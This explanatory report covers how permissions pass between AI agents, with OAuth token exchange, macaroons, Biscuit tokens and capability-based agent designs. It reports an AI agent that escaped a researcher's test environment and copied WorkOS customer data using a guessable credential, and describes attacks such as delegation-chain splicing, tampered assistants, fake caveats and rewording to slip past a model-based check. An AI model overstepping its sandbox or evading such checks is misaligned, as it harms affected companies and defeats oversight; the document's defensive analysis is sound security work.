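This resembled a passport office relying on a birth certificate, and the attacker gained more access than the test program had. The evidence came from inside Defang's own systems, so the label was not strictly a false root. Either tighter permissions for the test program or a separate check on who had approved the release could have stopped the attack.

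The attacker's access could have spread further because, until Defang replaced its credentials, anyone holding them could change code in the GitHub repositories that customers had connected. An automated job in one of those repositories could then receive the customer's cloud credentials, even though Defang had never stored them. Defang told customers to look for unfamiliar changes and restrict which jobs could receive cloud credentials.

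A routine scan found the suspicious activity on 23 November, and Defang replaced its credentials the same day. The stolen credentials had remained valid for 11 days. Some of the company's logs were not detailed enough to rule out further use during that time.

### WorkOS and the risk from a login supplier

On 4 November, Arghire (2026) grouped the WorkOS breach with those at Northflank and Trigger.dev in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*. Two days later, WorkOS announced that the intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment. The researcher had been using ARTEX to measure how well AI agents performed security tasks and had not meant the agent to contact WorkOS.

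WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) explains that the agent found an internal sales tool exposed to the internet. The tool accepted a predictable credential that developers had meant only for testing on their own machines. The tool already had access to the company's sales and support systems, so the agent could retrieve data from them.

The agent first got in on 25 October and copied records in bulk on 30 October. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of one of the connected systems only after the copying had ended. WorkOS then removed public access to the tool and revoked or replaced the credentials for its connected services. The researcher later confirmed deleting the data without sharing it.

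This case comes closest to a weak first check. The agent could guess the credential without stealing it from a legitimate user, so the credential was poor evidence of identity from the day someone put it into the live tool. The case doesn't exactly fit the definition of a false root, because no issuer granted the agent the credential. But as with a false root, WorkOS had to fix the check itself, and any access before 25 October is also suspect.

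The exposed data included contact details and summaries of sales calls and support discussions. WorkOS warned in its first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), that attackers could use such details to make fraudulent requests look legitimate. For example, a caller who knew about Ana's last support request might more easily persuade a helpdesk to reset her login.

A breach of WorkOS's login services could do far more harm, but the company found no evidence that the agent had reached them. Its products let employees use one company login for many applications. They also create accounts from a company's staff directory and control access for agents and MCP servers.

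Suppose the airline uses such a supplier to log in employees of its corporate customers. An attacker who controlled the supplier's live systems could have it confirm that he was Ana. He might also be able to impersonate employees of every other company that logs in through that supplier, however carefully those companies had checked their staff.

He could also add an invented employee to the directory data that the supplier sends to the airline. The airline would then open a genuine account for someone who did not exist, much as Brazilian offices issued papers to Victor Muller Ferreira. The account would be a false root that could keep working after the supplier removed the attacker and replaced its keys.

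## Choose how a permission is passed on

Most of those intruders could do only what somebody had already allowed a supplier or program to do. The designer of a delegation chain can't prevent every theft, but can limit what a thief can do with each stolen credential and make sure the logs show whether Ana or one of her agents acted. The four methods below are in rough order, starting with the one that records and restricts least.

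| Method | Who can tell afterwards who acted | What a thief gets | What it costs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the agent Ana's own key or token | Nobody, because every action appears to be Ana's | Whatever the key permits, up to everything Ana may do | Almost nothing until a theft, when replacing the key cuts off everything that uses it |
| Give the agent a standing account | The logs show the agent but not the person it served | Everything the agent may do for anyone | An owner who reviews the account and closes it |
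| Exchange the token at a central server | The token shows Ana and the current agent, and the server can log every hop | $800 at one airline for one hour | A call to the server at every hop, and a server that must stay up |
| Let the holder narrow the token | The final service sees the whole chain, but the company's server may not | The same narrow permission | Longer checks at each service, slower cancellation and no shared running total |

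An impostor who controls Ana's account can use any of the four methods. The choice of method affects how far the effects of a false root spread, but not how likely a false root is.

### Shared keys and standing accounts

If Ana gives the assistant her own API key, the calendar server can't tell the assistant from Ana. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this *impersonation*. In *delegation*, the assistant keeps its own identity and the token shows that it is acting for Ana.

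A server could limit impersonation by issuing a token in Ana's name that works only once, or only for her calendar. A thief would gain little from such a token, but the logs would still list the thief's actions under Ana's name, and she would struggle to show that she hadn't bought a disputed ticket.

A standing account is the agent's own login, with permissions that last until someone removes them. If the assistant serves 200 employees, its account needs access to all 200 calendars, and the calendar server has to rely on the assistant to open only Ana's when Ana asks. A thief who copies the credential can read every calendar. A standing account makes more sense for a job that serves no particular person, such as a nightly report on fares.

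### How a token exchange works

In a token exchange, a program trades one token for another at an authorization server. Ana's assistant could use it to get the booking agent's permission:

1. The assistant authenticates itself to the company's authorization server. If the server skipped this check, anyone who stole a token could trade it for others.
2. The assistant sends a *subject token*, which identifies the person it is making the request for. This is the spending token that Ana approved.
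3. It also sends an *actor token*, which identifies the party that will act. The booking agent has supplied this credential. Without an actor token, the exchange can produce only impersonation.
4. It states where the booking agent will use the new token and what scope it needs.
5. The server validates both tokens, applies the company's policy and issues the new token.

In step 4, asking for one destination at a time is safer because every scope applies at every destination. If the assistant asked for "read" and "buy" at both the calendar and the airline, the new token would permit both actions at both places.

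Most of the security depends on step 5, which Jones and colleagues leave largely to the company. Their standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. An optional "may_act" field in the subject token can list who may act for Ana, but the server has to be set up to enforce it.

The main contents of the booking agent's token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
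  "sub": "ana@company.example",
  "aud": "https://auth.airline.example",
  "scope": "flights:buy",
  "exp": 1796468400,
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The company's server is the issuer ("iss") and Ana is the subject ("sub"). The audience ("aud") is the airline's authorization server, where the booking agent will trade this token for one that the payment tool accepts. The expiry ("exp") is in seconds since the start of 1970 and falls at 11:00 UTC on 5 December 2026.

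The outer "act" entry identifies the current actor, the booking agent. The entry nested inside it identifies the assistant, which acted earlier. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest actor innermost. The $800 limit would go in a separate field defined by the Rich Authorization Requests extension.

The exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If the company cancels the assistant's token ten minutes later, the booking agent's token keeps working until 11:00 unless the company has built a way to cancel both.

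### Why earlier actors are information only

Jones and colleagues allow a service to consider only the token's main fields and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request. They call earlier actors "informational only". The airline may therefore refuse a request because it doesn't trust the booking agent, but not because the token lists the assistant as an earlier actor.

They present the nested entries as a history trail and don't argue for the rule at length, but the rule makes sense given the format. A nested entry identifies a party and has no expiry, audience or signature of its own. The server's signature covers the whole token, so nobody can alter an entry afterwards. But the server may have copied the entry from an earlier token, perhaps one that another company issued, with no way to check that the hop took place.

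Even an accurate history can be misleading. A developer named Binula told the OAuth mailing list that when one actor exchanged a token twice, it appeared twice in the chain. The standard doesn't specify whether a server should keep or merge the duplicates. If the airline refused chains with more than three actors, it might reject a chain with fewer because one agent had exchanged its token several times.

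A service that needs to know about earlier hops should have the issuer check them and put the result in a main field of the token. For example, the company could confirm that only approved agents handled the task and add a field that says so. The airline would still rely on the company, but on a statement the company made deliberately. The airline can keep the nested entries in its logs, where investigators should treat them as leads to confirm.

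### A recorded chain that never took place

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a report sent to the OAuth mailing list in February 2026, described how a server that follows the standard could sign a false delegation history. This can happen because the server checks the subject token and the actor token separately, and the standard doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same task.

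Suppose Ana's colleague Ben has an expenses assistant that regularly delegates to a refunds agent. An attacker who controls Ana's assistant obtains a credential identifying the refunds agent, perhaps from a shared log. The attacker then requests a token exchange with Ana's token as the subject and the refunds agent's credential as the actor. Because both are genuine, the server issues a token in which the refunds agent acts for Ana on the assistant's behalf. The refunds agent had permission to work only for Ben, and may have had no part in the request.

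The false token can affect access even though earlier actors are only informational, because it names the refunds agent as the current actor, and the standard lets services base decisions on the current actor. According to the report, companies also use the history of earlier actors for audits and for rules about whether a human was involved.

The attack is hard to carry out, though, because it requires a compromised agent, another agent's credential and a server that doesn't check whether the two may be combined. The scenarios in Chiradeep's (2026) report are hypothetical, and its one real precedent, a flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID login service, was a poor match. Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services replied that the flaw came from unsigned tokens and a missing check on which customer they belonged to, and Chiradeep conceded that the connection was weaker than first presented.

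The proposed fix has two main parts. The server should require the subject token's audience to match the actor, so a token addressed to the booking agent would not work with the refunds agent's credential. It should also check, through "may_act" or a similar policy, that this actor may work for Ana. The audience check isn't enough by itself, because a compromised assistant could first ask the server for a token addressed to the refunds agent. The policy check doesn't show that the actor's credential came from the same task.

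Real systems complicate both checks. A busy agent may run as 50 copies with 50 identifiers, so the server has to match them all to one agent. An agent with a refresh token may also be able to get new access tokens without repeating the checks, even after Ana has withdrawn her consent. Chiradeep recommends rechecking the delegation at each refresh.

Ayesha Dissanayaka, who is working on a draft about agents that act for users, agreed that the standard has a gap but objected to listing every permitted agent in advance. An assistant often doesn't know which agents it will need until the task is under way. Dissanayaka's group was considering an approval step at each exchange instead. Chiradeep supported this but noted that every hop would have to wait for the authorization server, and that all delegation would stop if that server failed.

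Lombardo wanted more guidance but no new mandatory rules, because each server's operator has to judge the risk of an exchange. He also thought a standard for chains of actors belonged in a separate document. Chiradeep accepted that and then asked only that the specification name the attacks, so that developers would know to consider them. None of the standard's five authors took part in this discussion.

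The OAuth working group keeps a list of newly discovered attacks. The July 2026 version, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), describes four, and chain splicing is not among them. A company that uses token exchange should therefore check how its own server pairs subjects with actors.

### Signed delegation records

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the token carry a fuller history alongside the "act" entries, recording who delegated to whom and when at each hop. Each record can also include the scope, a detailed policy such as "one airline, up to $800", and a reference to Ana's original consent. That reference leads to her click on the consent screen, not to the passport check behind her account.

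The authorization server must sign every record. The delegating agent should sign as well, but its signature is optional. The agent's signature is meant to stop a compromised server from inventing a delegation by itself. But such a server could leave that signature out, so the protection works only if the airline rejects records without the agent's signature.

The airline would check the signatures and confirm that the agent that received the permission in one record is the one that passes it on in the next, and that the latest recipient matches the current actor. It would also check that the permission never widens. This is easy for simple scopes, but comparing two policies written in an expressive policy language may be computationally intractable. In that case, Liu and colleagues let the airline rely on the server's signature.

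These checks would expose a missing hop, but not a compromised assistant that openly asked to delegate to the refunds agent, because the record of that request would be accurate. The server has to either refuse that request or ask Ana about it.

The proposal lets the server pause an exchange and ask Ana for approval, showing her the agent, the permission and the purpose. Liu and colleagues recommend this for agents that are new to her, for high-risk actions such as payments, and for most delegations to another organization. The server ties her answer to that request, so if the only seat left costs $870, her approval would cover a new permission for that amount. A2A does not define what such an approval covers.

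Each record adds roughly 500 to 1,000 bytes to a token, so five hops can add as much as 5 kilobytes. Many web systems limit a request's headers to 8 kilobytes in total. The proposal recommends a maximum of five hops. The server can also store the chain and send a reference to it instead, which requires another call.

The rules for delegation across several companies need more work. One passage requires the final service to verify each record with the key of the server that issued it, but another has the receiving company's server re-sign all the earlier records. If that server re-signs them, the final service has to trust it for every earlier hop.

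A rival proposal, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), lets a company choose between a chain that the server vouches for and one in which each agent also signs its own step. The company can also show a service the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor. Hiding earlier actors protects business relationships, but the service then can't base decisions on them. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) would instead have each hop add a signed receipt that records which issuer added it.

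### Checking at the final service without a central server

With signed records, an agent still has to contact a server at every hop. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) removes the need to do so. Ana's company would issue a root token that permits $1,500 of spending for 24 hours. The assistant would then create a narrower token for the booking agent, and the final service would receive both tokens.

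The new token contains a *hash* of its parent, a short value calculated from the parent's exact contents. Any change to the parent would produce a different hash, so an attacker can't attach the new token to a broader parent. The final service makes eight checks and refuses the request if any of them fails:

1. Every token has a valid signature, and the first verifies under a trusted root key.
2. Each token contains the correct hash of its parent.
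3. The chain is no longer than the first token permits.
4. No token permits more than its parent.
5. All the tokens are in date, and none outlasts its parent.
6. The sender proves that it holds the private key tied to the last token.
7. No token appears on a stored list of cancelled tokens.
8. The last token permits the requested action.

The fourth check treats a missing limit as no limit, so if the root token has a $1,500 maximum, a later token without a maximum fails. The service must also refuse the action if it finds a kind of limit it doesn't recognize.

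The sixth check stops a thief who has a copy of the token but not the holder's private key. Companies can tie centrally issued tokens to keys in the same way, as Liu and colleagues recommend. But the August version of Asor's proposal did not specify whose key must sign each later token. If a service accepted any valid signature, a thief with a copy of the root token could create a narrower token, tie it to his own key and pass the sixth check. The service should require the holder of the parent token to sign each new one. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its version on this rule.

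Offline checking also can't track the total granted across agents. If the assistant gave three agents $800 each, all three tokens would pass because each is under the $1,500 limit, yet the agents could spend $2,400 together. Asor leaves it to the company's other systems to limit how many agents receive a permission. A central server can subtract each grant from what remains.

Cancellation is also slower. If the final service updates its list every hour, it may accept a cancelled token for most of an hour. Asor recommends that tokens for individual actions last only seconds or minutes, which limits the exposure however old the list is. The assistant's own token remains valid after the assistant creates a narrower one, so a thief who takes over the assistant still gets the full $1,500.

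The company may also have no record of what happened. Its server issued the root token and took no part in later hops, so investigators would have to ask the airline for the rest of the chain.

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a similar design that can limit the arguments an agent passes to a tool. Both designs build on older capability tokens such as macaroons.

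### Where the drafts stood in late 2026

Almost all these proposals are internet drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes OAuth. A draft expires after six months unless its authors renew it, and many never become standards.

| Draft | Latest known version | Expires | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, signed records | June 2026 | 8 December 2026 | Individual proposal |
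| Prasad and colleagues, actor chains | June 2026 | 17 December 2026 | Individual proposal |
| Niyikiza, offline narrowing | June 2026 | 17 December 2026 | Individual proposal |
| Li and colleagues, offline narrowing | July 2026 | 25 January 2027 | Individual proposal |
| Asor, offline narrowing | September 2026 | 7 March 2027 | Individual proposal |

The method for carrying a permission from one company to another is further along. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Schwenkschuster, 2026) is a working group document that reached version 17 in July. According to the IETF's summary, it has strong support and many implementations, including one in Keycloak.

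### One company, several companies and offline tasks

**Within one company**, the best choice is token exchange at the company's own authorization server. The company already needs that server to log people in, and the server can also keep Ana's running total, refuse odd pairings of subject and actor, and log every hop. Tokens that last 5 to 15 minutes, as Liu and colleagues suggest, limit what a thief can do. A shared key is appropriate only for a service that offers nothing better, and each agent should then have its own key, with the narrowest scope available.

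**Several companies** working together should use an exchange at each border, as Ana's company and the airline do. Each company keeps control of its own permissions, but the airline has to trust the other company's key and its checks on people. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) finds that existing bearer tokens typically have no built-in way to verify that permissions narrowed at every hop. Until there is a settled standard for signed records, the two companies should agree in writing on which hops each will log and for how long.

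Letting the holder narrow the token suits **short offline tasks**, where the agent can't reach the server or can't wait for it, and a mistake would do little harm. For instance, an agent at a warehouse with a poor connection could let another agent open one storage locker for five minutes. The lock would need only the company's public key and a recent list of cancelled tokens. This method is a poor fit for spending unless the final service can count every payment made under the root token. Because the drafts may still change, it is safest to start where one company controls both the agents and the lock.

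## Limit each hop with capabilities

An agent that narrows its own token before passing it on uses an idea from 1960s operating systems. A *capability* is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and permits stated actions on it. A program needs a capability to reach the resource, and any holder can take the actions it permits.

Most systems keep a list for each resource of who may use it, and look up the requester on every call. The list for Ana's calendar might contain Ana and her assistant. In a capability system, the assistant holds a token for the calendar, and the calendar server checks that token instead of a list.

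### Where the idea comes from

Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog by software developers, traces capabilities to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. In their design, the operating system kept a list of capabilities for each running computation. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a piece of memory, and specified what the computation could do with it. Programs could use the entries but not write new ones, so they could not forge a permission.

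Mark Miller's thesis *Robust Composition* applied the idea to the objects inside a program. As *Vouchsafe* (2026) summarizes it, a program's authority over an object comes from having a *reference*, which it uses to reach the object. A program has a reference only if it started with one, created the object or received the reference from another program that had it. A designer can therefore follow the references to find out which programs could ever use an object. Similarly, Ana's booking agent can pay an airline only if a party that could already pay gave it the means.

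### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities comes from an accident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a compiler destroyed the company's billing records.

Users could tell the compiler which file should receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the billing file. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the bills.

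The user had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission on the user's behalf. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy because it has authority from two sources and cannot keep them apart.

The obvious repairs did not work well. Having the compiler refuse every file in its own directory would have blocked users who had a legitimate reason to write there. Having it refuse only the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files unprotected. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but then found that some programs needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

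In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. The user could not have supplied one for the billing file because he had none. Hardy reports that his later capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems built on access lists. He worked for a company that made a capability system, so his comparison is not neutral.

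### Ana's booking agent as the deputy

Suppose the booking agent serves 200 employees, each with a travel budget. For brevity, this example omits the token exchange at the airline's server.

**With permission attached to the agent's identity**, the payment tool has a list on which the booking agent may charge all 200 budgets:

1. Ana's assistant asks for an $800 ticket and gives the number of the budget to charge.
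2. An attacker has tampered with the assistant, so the number belongs to Ana's colleague Ben.
3. The booking agent asks the payment tool to charge Ben's budget.
4. The payment tool confirms that the request came from the booking agent and that the booking agent may charge this budget. It takes Ben's money.

Both of the payment tool's checks gave the correct result, but the tool checked only the booking agent. Neither Ana nor her assistant had permission to spend Ben's money.

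The company could tell the booking agent to charge only the budget of the person who asked. That rule would fail when a manager books for her team or a department shares a budget, and the exceptions would soon pile up as they did at Tymshare. A language model might also apply the rule inconsistently or make an exception in response to a persuasive message.

**With permission attached to the request**, the booking agent has no standing access to any budget:

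1. The assistant sends a token that permits up to $800 from Ana's budget, at one airline, within an hour.
2. The booking agent sends this token to the payment tool along with the flight details. There is no separate budget number.
3. The payment tool checks the token and charges the budget that it names.

To charge Ben's budget, the attacker would now need a token for it, and the assistant has never held one.

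But the booking agent may be working for Ben at the same time and hold his token too. If it keeps all its tokens together and tries them until one works, it becomes a confused deputy again. Hardy's solution requires the compiler to state which capability it is using each time. Ana's company can do the same by having ordinary software, not the language model, attach the token that arrived with the request and delete it when the task ends.

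### The attenuation rule

A party's authority is the set of all requests that verifiers would accept from it. The attenuation rule is then:

authority(hop n) ⊆ authority(hop n−1) ⊆ … ⊆ authority(root)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. "Pay this airline $600 at 10:30" is in the booking agent's set, the assistant's and Ana's. "Pay this airline $1,200" is only in the assistant's and Ana's, and "send mail" is only in Ana's.

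Every limit has to stay the same or get tighter. A token that cuts the money to $800 but extends the time from a day to a week is not narrower, because it permits some requests that the earlier one did not. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, state an exact version for their agent system. If a, r, b, e and d are the action, resource, number of calls, expiry and number of further hops allowed, and the marked letters belong to the new token, then:

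a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Since d has to fall at every hop, no chain can continue indefinitely.

A central server can enforce the rule by comparing each new permission with the old one, but this works only as long as the comparison has no bugs and nobody misconfigures it. Some tokens don't need this comparison because their holders cannot create a token with wider permissions.

### How macaroons enforce the rule

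*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose holder can add restrictions, called *caveats*, without contacting the service that issued it. The method uses HMAC, a function that calculates a short code from a secret key and a message. Anyone with the key can calculate the code for any message, but someone who has only messages and their codes can't work out the key or the code for a new message.

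A macaroon chains these codes together:

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, restriction i)

K is a root key that only the service holds, and id identifies the token. Each code becomes the key for the next one. The finished token contains the identifier, the restrictions and only the last code.

Suppose the payment service issues a macaroon to Ana's assistant, which narrows it for the booking agent:

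| Who adds it | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service | token 4821 | s₀ = HMAC(K, text) |
| Payment service | total ≤ $1,500 | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, text) |
| Assistant | airline = Northern | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, text) |
| Assistant | total ≤ $800 | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, text) |
| Assistant | time < 11:00 | s₄ = HMAC(s₃, text) |

The assistant receives s₁ and gives the booking agent s₄. When the booking agent presents its token, the payment service recalculates the codes from K and compares the last one with s₄. If they match, it checks that the request meets every restriction.

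The booking agent can add a restriction because it has s₄, the key for the next step. It could limit the token to one flight by calculating HMAC(s₄, "flight = 204"). It cannot remove the 11:00 limit, because a token without that line needs the code s₃. The assistant used s₃ as a key to calculate s₄, and nobody can work backwards from an HMAC code to its key. If the booking agent deletes the line but leaves s₄ in place, the service calculates s₃, which doesn't match. Adding "total ≤ $5,000" has no effect, because the $800 limit still applies.

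The attenuation rule follows directly:

authority(hop n) = authority(hop n−1) ∩ {requests that satisfy restriction n}

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of two sets, and an overlap is never larger than either set.

The guarantee covers the restrictions in the token, but what an unrestricted token permits depends on the service. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a read-only storage service that later adds a delete operation. Old macaroons that did not mention operations would then permit deletion, so the service should refuse the new operation unless a token explicitly allows it.

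### Confirmation from another service

A macaroon can also require the holder to get fresh confirmation from someone else. Birgisson and colleagues call this a third-party caveat and consider it their main innovation. The assistant could use one to make the company's login service confirm, just before payment, that Ana's account is still open:

1. The assistant picks a new secret key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the token. The login service can read one copy, which comes with the condition to check. The payment service can read the other.
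2. The booking agent sends the first copy to the login service.
3. The login service checks the condition and returns a second, short-lived macaroon made with the new key.
4. The booking agent's software ties this second macaroon to the first, so that a fraudulent website could not collect it and use it elsewhere.
5. The payment service decrypts its own copy of the key and uses it to check the confirmation.

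The payment service doesn't need an agreement with the login service or need to learn who Ana is. Such confirmation is one of the few ways to add new evidence to a chain after the root. It helps against a false root only if the confirming party has its own evidence. For example, if the helpdesk has reset Ana's login for an impostor, the login service will still confirm that everything is in order.

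### Mistakes that macaroons allow

Agents don't have K, so they can't check a macaroon's code and must rely on the restrictions they can read. *CAPMAS* (2026) shows how a dishonest agent could exploit this. Suppose it holds a $1,500 token and adds the line "total ≤ $800" without recalculating the code. The next agent sees the line, assumes the limit is in force and adds only a time limit. An accomplice further down the chain deletes the false line, and the token works for $1,500. The attenuation rule still holds, since nobody has more authority than the first agent had, but the second agent has passed on more than it intended. It could have prevented this by adding every limit it cared about, even one that already appeared on the token.

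Using HMAC does not by itself produce attenuation. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, an experiment from November 2026, examined delegation among agents that shared a single key. A valid code proved that someone with the key had made it, but any agent with the key could write a new permission of any scope. The paper attributes the weakness to sharing the key and notes that the codes worked correctly. In a macaroon, only the issuing service has K, and each holder has a code that is useful only for adding to its own list.

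This also limits where macaroons are useful. If the airline and a hotel both had to check the same macaroon, both would need K, and either could then forge one. In a talk on using macaroons as OAuth tokens, Madden (2024) listed as further drawbacks that there is no official standard and that developers do not much like the software library that serves as an unofficial one.

### How Biscuit tokens differ

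Biscuit tokens use public-key signatures instead of a shared secret. The issuer signs the token's first block with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. To narrow the token, the holder adds a block of further checks and signs it with a temporary key that came with the token. The holder then includes a new temporary key for the next holder and destroys the old one. A later holder can't remove the block without the destroyed key. According to *Biscuit authentication and authorization token*, the documentation for one of Biscuit's software libraries, holders can narrow a token offline, and a token with a changed or missing block fails the signature check.

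| | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can check it | The service that holds the root key | Anyone with the issuer's public key |
| Who can issue a new root token | Anyone who can check one | Only the holder of the private key |
| How it expresses limits | Conditions that each service defines | A small logic language |
| Main cost | One service has to do all the checking | Larger tokens and slower calculations |

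Biscuit is therefore the better choice when several companies have to check the same chain. A macaroon is enough when one service both issues the tokens and receives them back.

The difference in speed between HMACs and public-key signatures used to matter more. Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC and 458 microseconds for a signature with RSA, an older public-key method. Biscuit uses a faster method, and Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, measured 0.745 milliseconds to check a Biscuit token with five delegations.

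An attacker could use the logic language to write rules so complicated that checking them ties up the server. Prakash recommends a fixed set of four simple rules for ordinary use and a cap of 1,000 calculation steps for anything more elaborate.

### What narrowing saves when a thief copies a token

A thief who copies Ana's own token can read her mail and spend $10,000 a month until someone notices. After three months, he can have spent $30,000 and may have used her mailbox to reset the passwords of other accounts. A thief who copies the booking agent's token can't read her mail and can spend at most $800, at one airline, within an hour. That limit is the same whether the company notices that day or three months later.

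The $800 figure is correct only if the payment service adds up the payments already made with the token. If it checks each payment against the limit separately, the thief can make thirteen payments of $800 before the hour is up, for a total of $10,400, which is more than Ana's monthly allowance.

This is a realistic mistake. In Prakash's system, a token's budget is a ceiling, but the token check does not compare it with earlier spending. The software that runs the agents has to track the total.

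The safest method is to keep a running total for every grant in the chain. When the booking agent tries to buy a $500 ticket, the payment service checks whether the purchase would put the booking agent, the assistant or Ana over their limit. If so, it refuses the payment. Otherwise, it adds $500 to all three totals. This also stops several agents from together spending more than the assistant's limit when the assistant gives each of them $800. If the payment service runs on several machines, they have to share the totals, or a thief could spend $800 through each one.

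### Check a chain from leaf to root

The *leaf* is the last token in the chain, the one that arrives with the request. From there the service works back to the root:

| Place | Check | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf | The sender is the party the token was meant for | The flight-search agent presents the booking agent's token |
| Leaf | The token permits this request | The booking agent tries to pay a hotel |
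| Leaf | The token is in date and has enough money left | A payment arrives at 11:05, or a $500 ticket follows one for $400 |
| Every hop | The signature is valid | Someone has changed $800 to $8,000 |
| Every hop | The giver is the party that received the previous grant | The booking agent's grant comes from the flight-search agent, which had no money to give |
| Every hop | The grant is no wider than the one before | A correctly signed $2,000 grant follows one for $1,500 |
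| Every hop | The chain is not too long | There is a fourth hop where the root allows three |
| Every hop | Nobody has cancelled the grant | The booking token is in date, but Ana has withdrawn the assistant's permission |
| Root | The first signature matches a key the service already trusts | The chain is consistent throughout but starts at an unknown issuer |

The service must not act until it has verified the root, because without that check a stranger could have written the whole chain. It should also repeat the checks for each request. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's software never reuses the result of an earlier check, and it accepts a chain only if every hop and the root are valid at the same time.

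A macaroon is an exception to the order. The service has to start at the root because each code is the key for the next. If someone has altered a line, the only sign is a mismatch between the final codes, so the service can't identify the altered line.

Clear error messages help investigators. Prakash's system separates authentication failures, such as a bad signature or an expired token, from authorization failures, such as a request over budget. An agent that keeps exceeding its budget may have misunderstood its task, while repeated bad signatures more likely mean tampering or a badly configured key.

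All of this depends on services making the checks. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers.

### Four designs for agents

Prakash's **Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)** uses an ordinary signed token for a single hop and a Biscuit token for longer chains. The Biscuit token's first block sets the permitted tools, the budget, the expiry and the maximum number of delegations, which is three by default. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block with narrower limits and a short statement of purpose. The last agent can add a record of what it did and what it cost. Other parties can confirm who wrote that record, but they can't confirm that it is true unless someone else checks the work and signs as well.

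**AgentCap**, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, issues a new token for every tool call. In their banking example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. Before issuing a token, the system checks where the important details came from. If a payment's recipient appears only in a document the agent has read, not in the user's instructions, the system refuses to issue the token. It can also forbid an agent from holding two permissions that are dangerous together, such as access to private data and a way to send it out.

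Each refusal lowers the agent's trust score by 30 percent. With the default settings, an agent loses its permission to change anything after two incidents, and all its permissions after three.

Because its many interacting rules can contradict one another, AgentCap includes a program that checks them before use. In a customer-service example, the program found that nobody could delete a customer's record, because one rule required a permission that another excluded.

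**SentinelAgent** (Patil, 2026) is designed for US government agencies that pass work to one another and to contractors. Agents can't sign their own grants, so a central service compares each requested permission with the previous one, signs it if it is no wider, and attaches a list of the exact calls the agent may make. The service also uses a language model to judge whether the subtask fits the user's original purpose, and it checks the type of result that comes back. Patil acknowledges that anyone who took over the service could defeat all of these protections. In a simulation where two of three copies of the service had to sign each grant, the system survived the failure of any one copy.

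**InterSAGE** (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity card, signed by a central registry, that names the agent's developer, code, operator and the setting in which it runs. The developer declares all the permissions the agent could ever have, and the operator chooses a subset. When two agents work together, they may use only the permissions they both have.

That last rule would protect Ben's budget. The booking agent could charge all 200 budgets, but while working with Ana's assistant it could use only the permissions the assistant also had. The drawback is that an agent can't delegate tasks it isn't allowed to do itself to a specialist, which is often the reason for using one.

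### Who wrote the tests

| System | Tests by its own authors | Tests by others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash, AIP | Six attacks, each repeated 100 times | None | Blocked all 600 attempts |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, AgentCap | Five scenarios and 593 software tests | 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent | Blocked every unauthorized action in the scenarios; results on the outside tests varied by model |
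| Patil, SentinelAgent | 150 attacks and 366 harmless tasks, plus smaller sets | None | Blocked all 150 attacks and no harmless task |
| Zou and colleagues, InterSAGE | None | None | A comparison on paper |

AIP's 600 attempts amount to six tests, because a fixed check returns the same result each time. An ordinary signed token blocked four of the six attacks. Ordinary tokens have no rules about the other two, which were delegating beyond the permitted depth and delegating without a stated purpose. A dishonest agent can easily satisfy the rule on purposes by writing "flight booking" in the field.

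SentinelAgent's perfect score should also be treated with caution, because Patil admits to designing both the defence and the benchmark, and to building each kind of attack so that one of the checks could catch it. The list of permitted calls stopped 130 of the 150 attacks, and the check on results stopped the other 20. When the attacker carefully reworded the attacks, the language model's judgement of purpose caught only 13 percent of them. An attack that used a permitted call, returned a permitted type of result and sounded innocent would get through.

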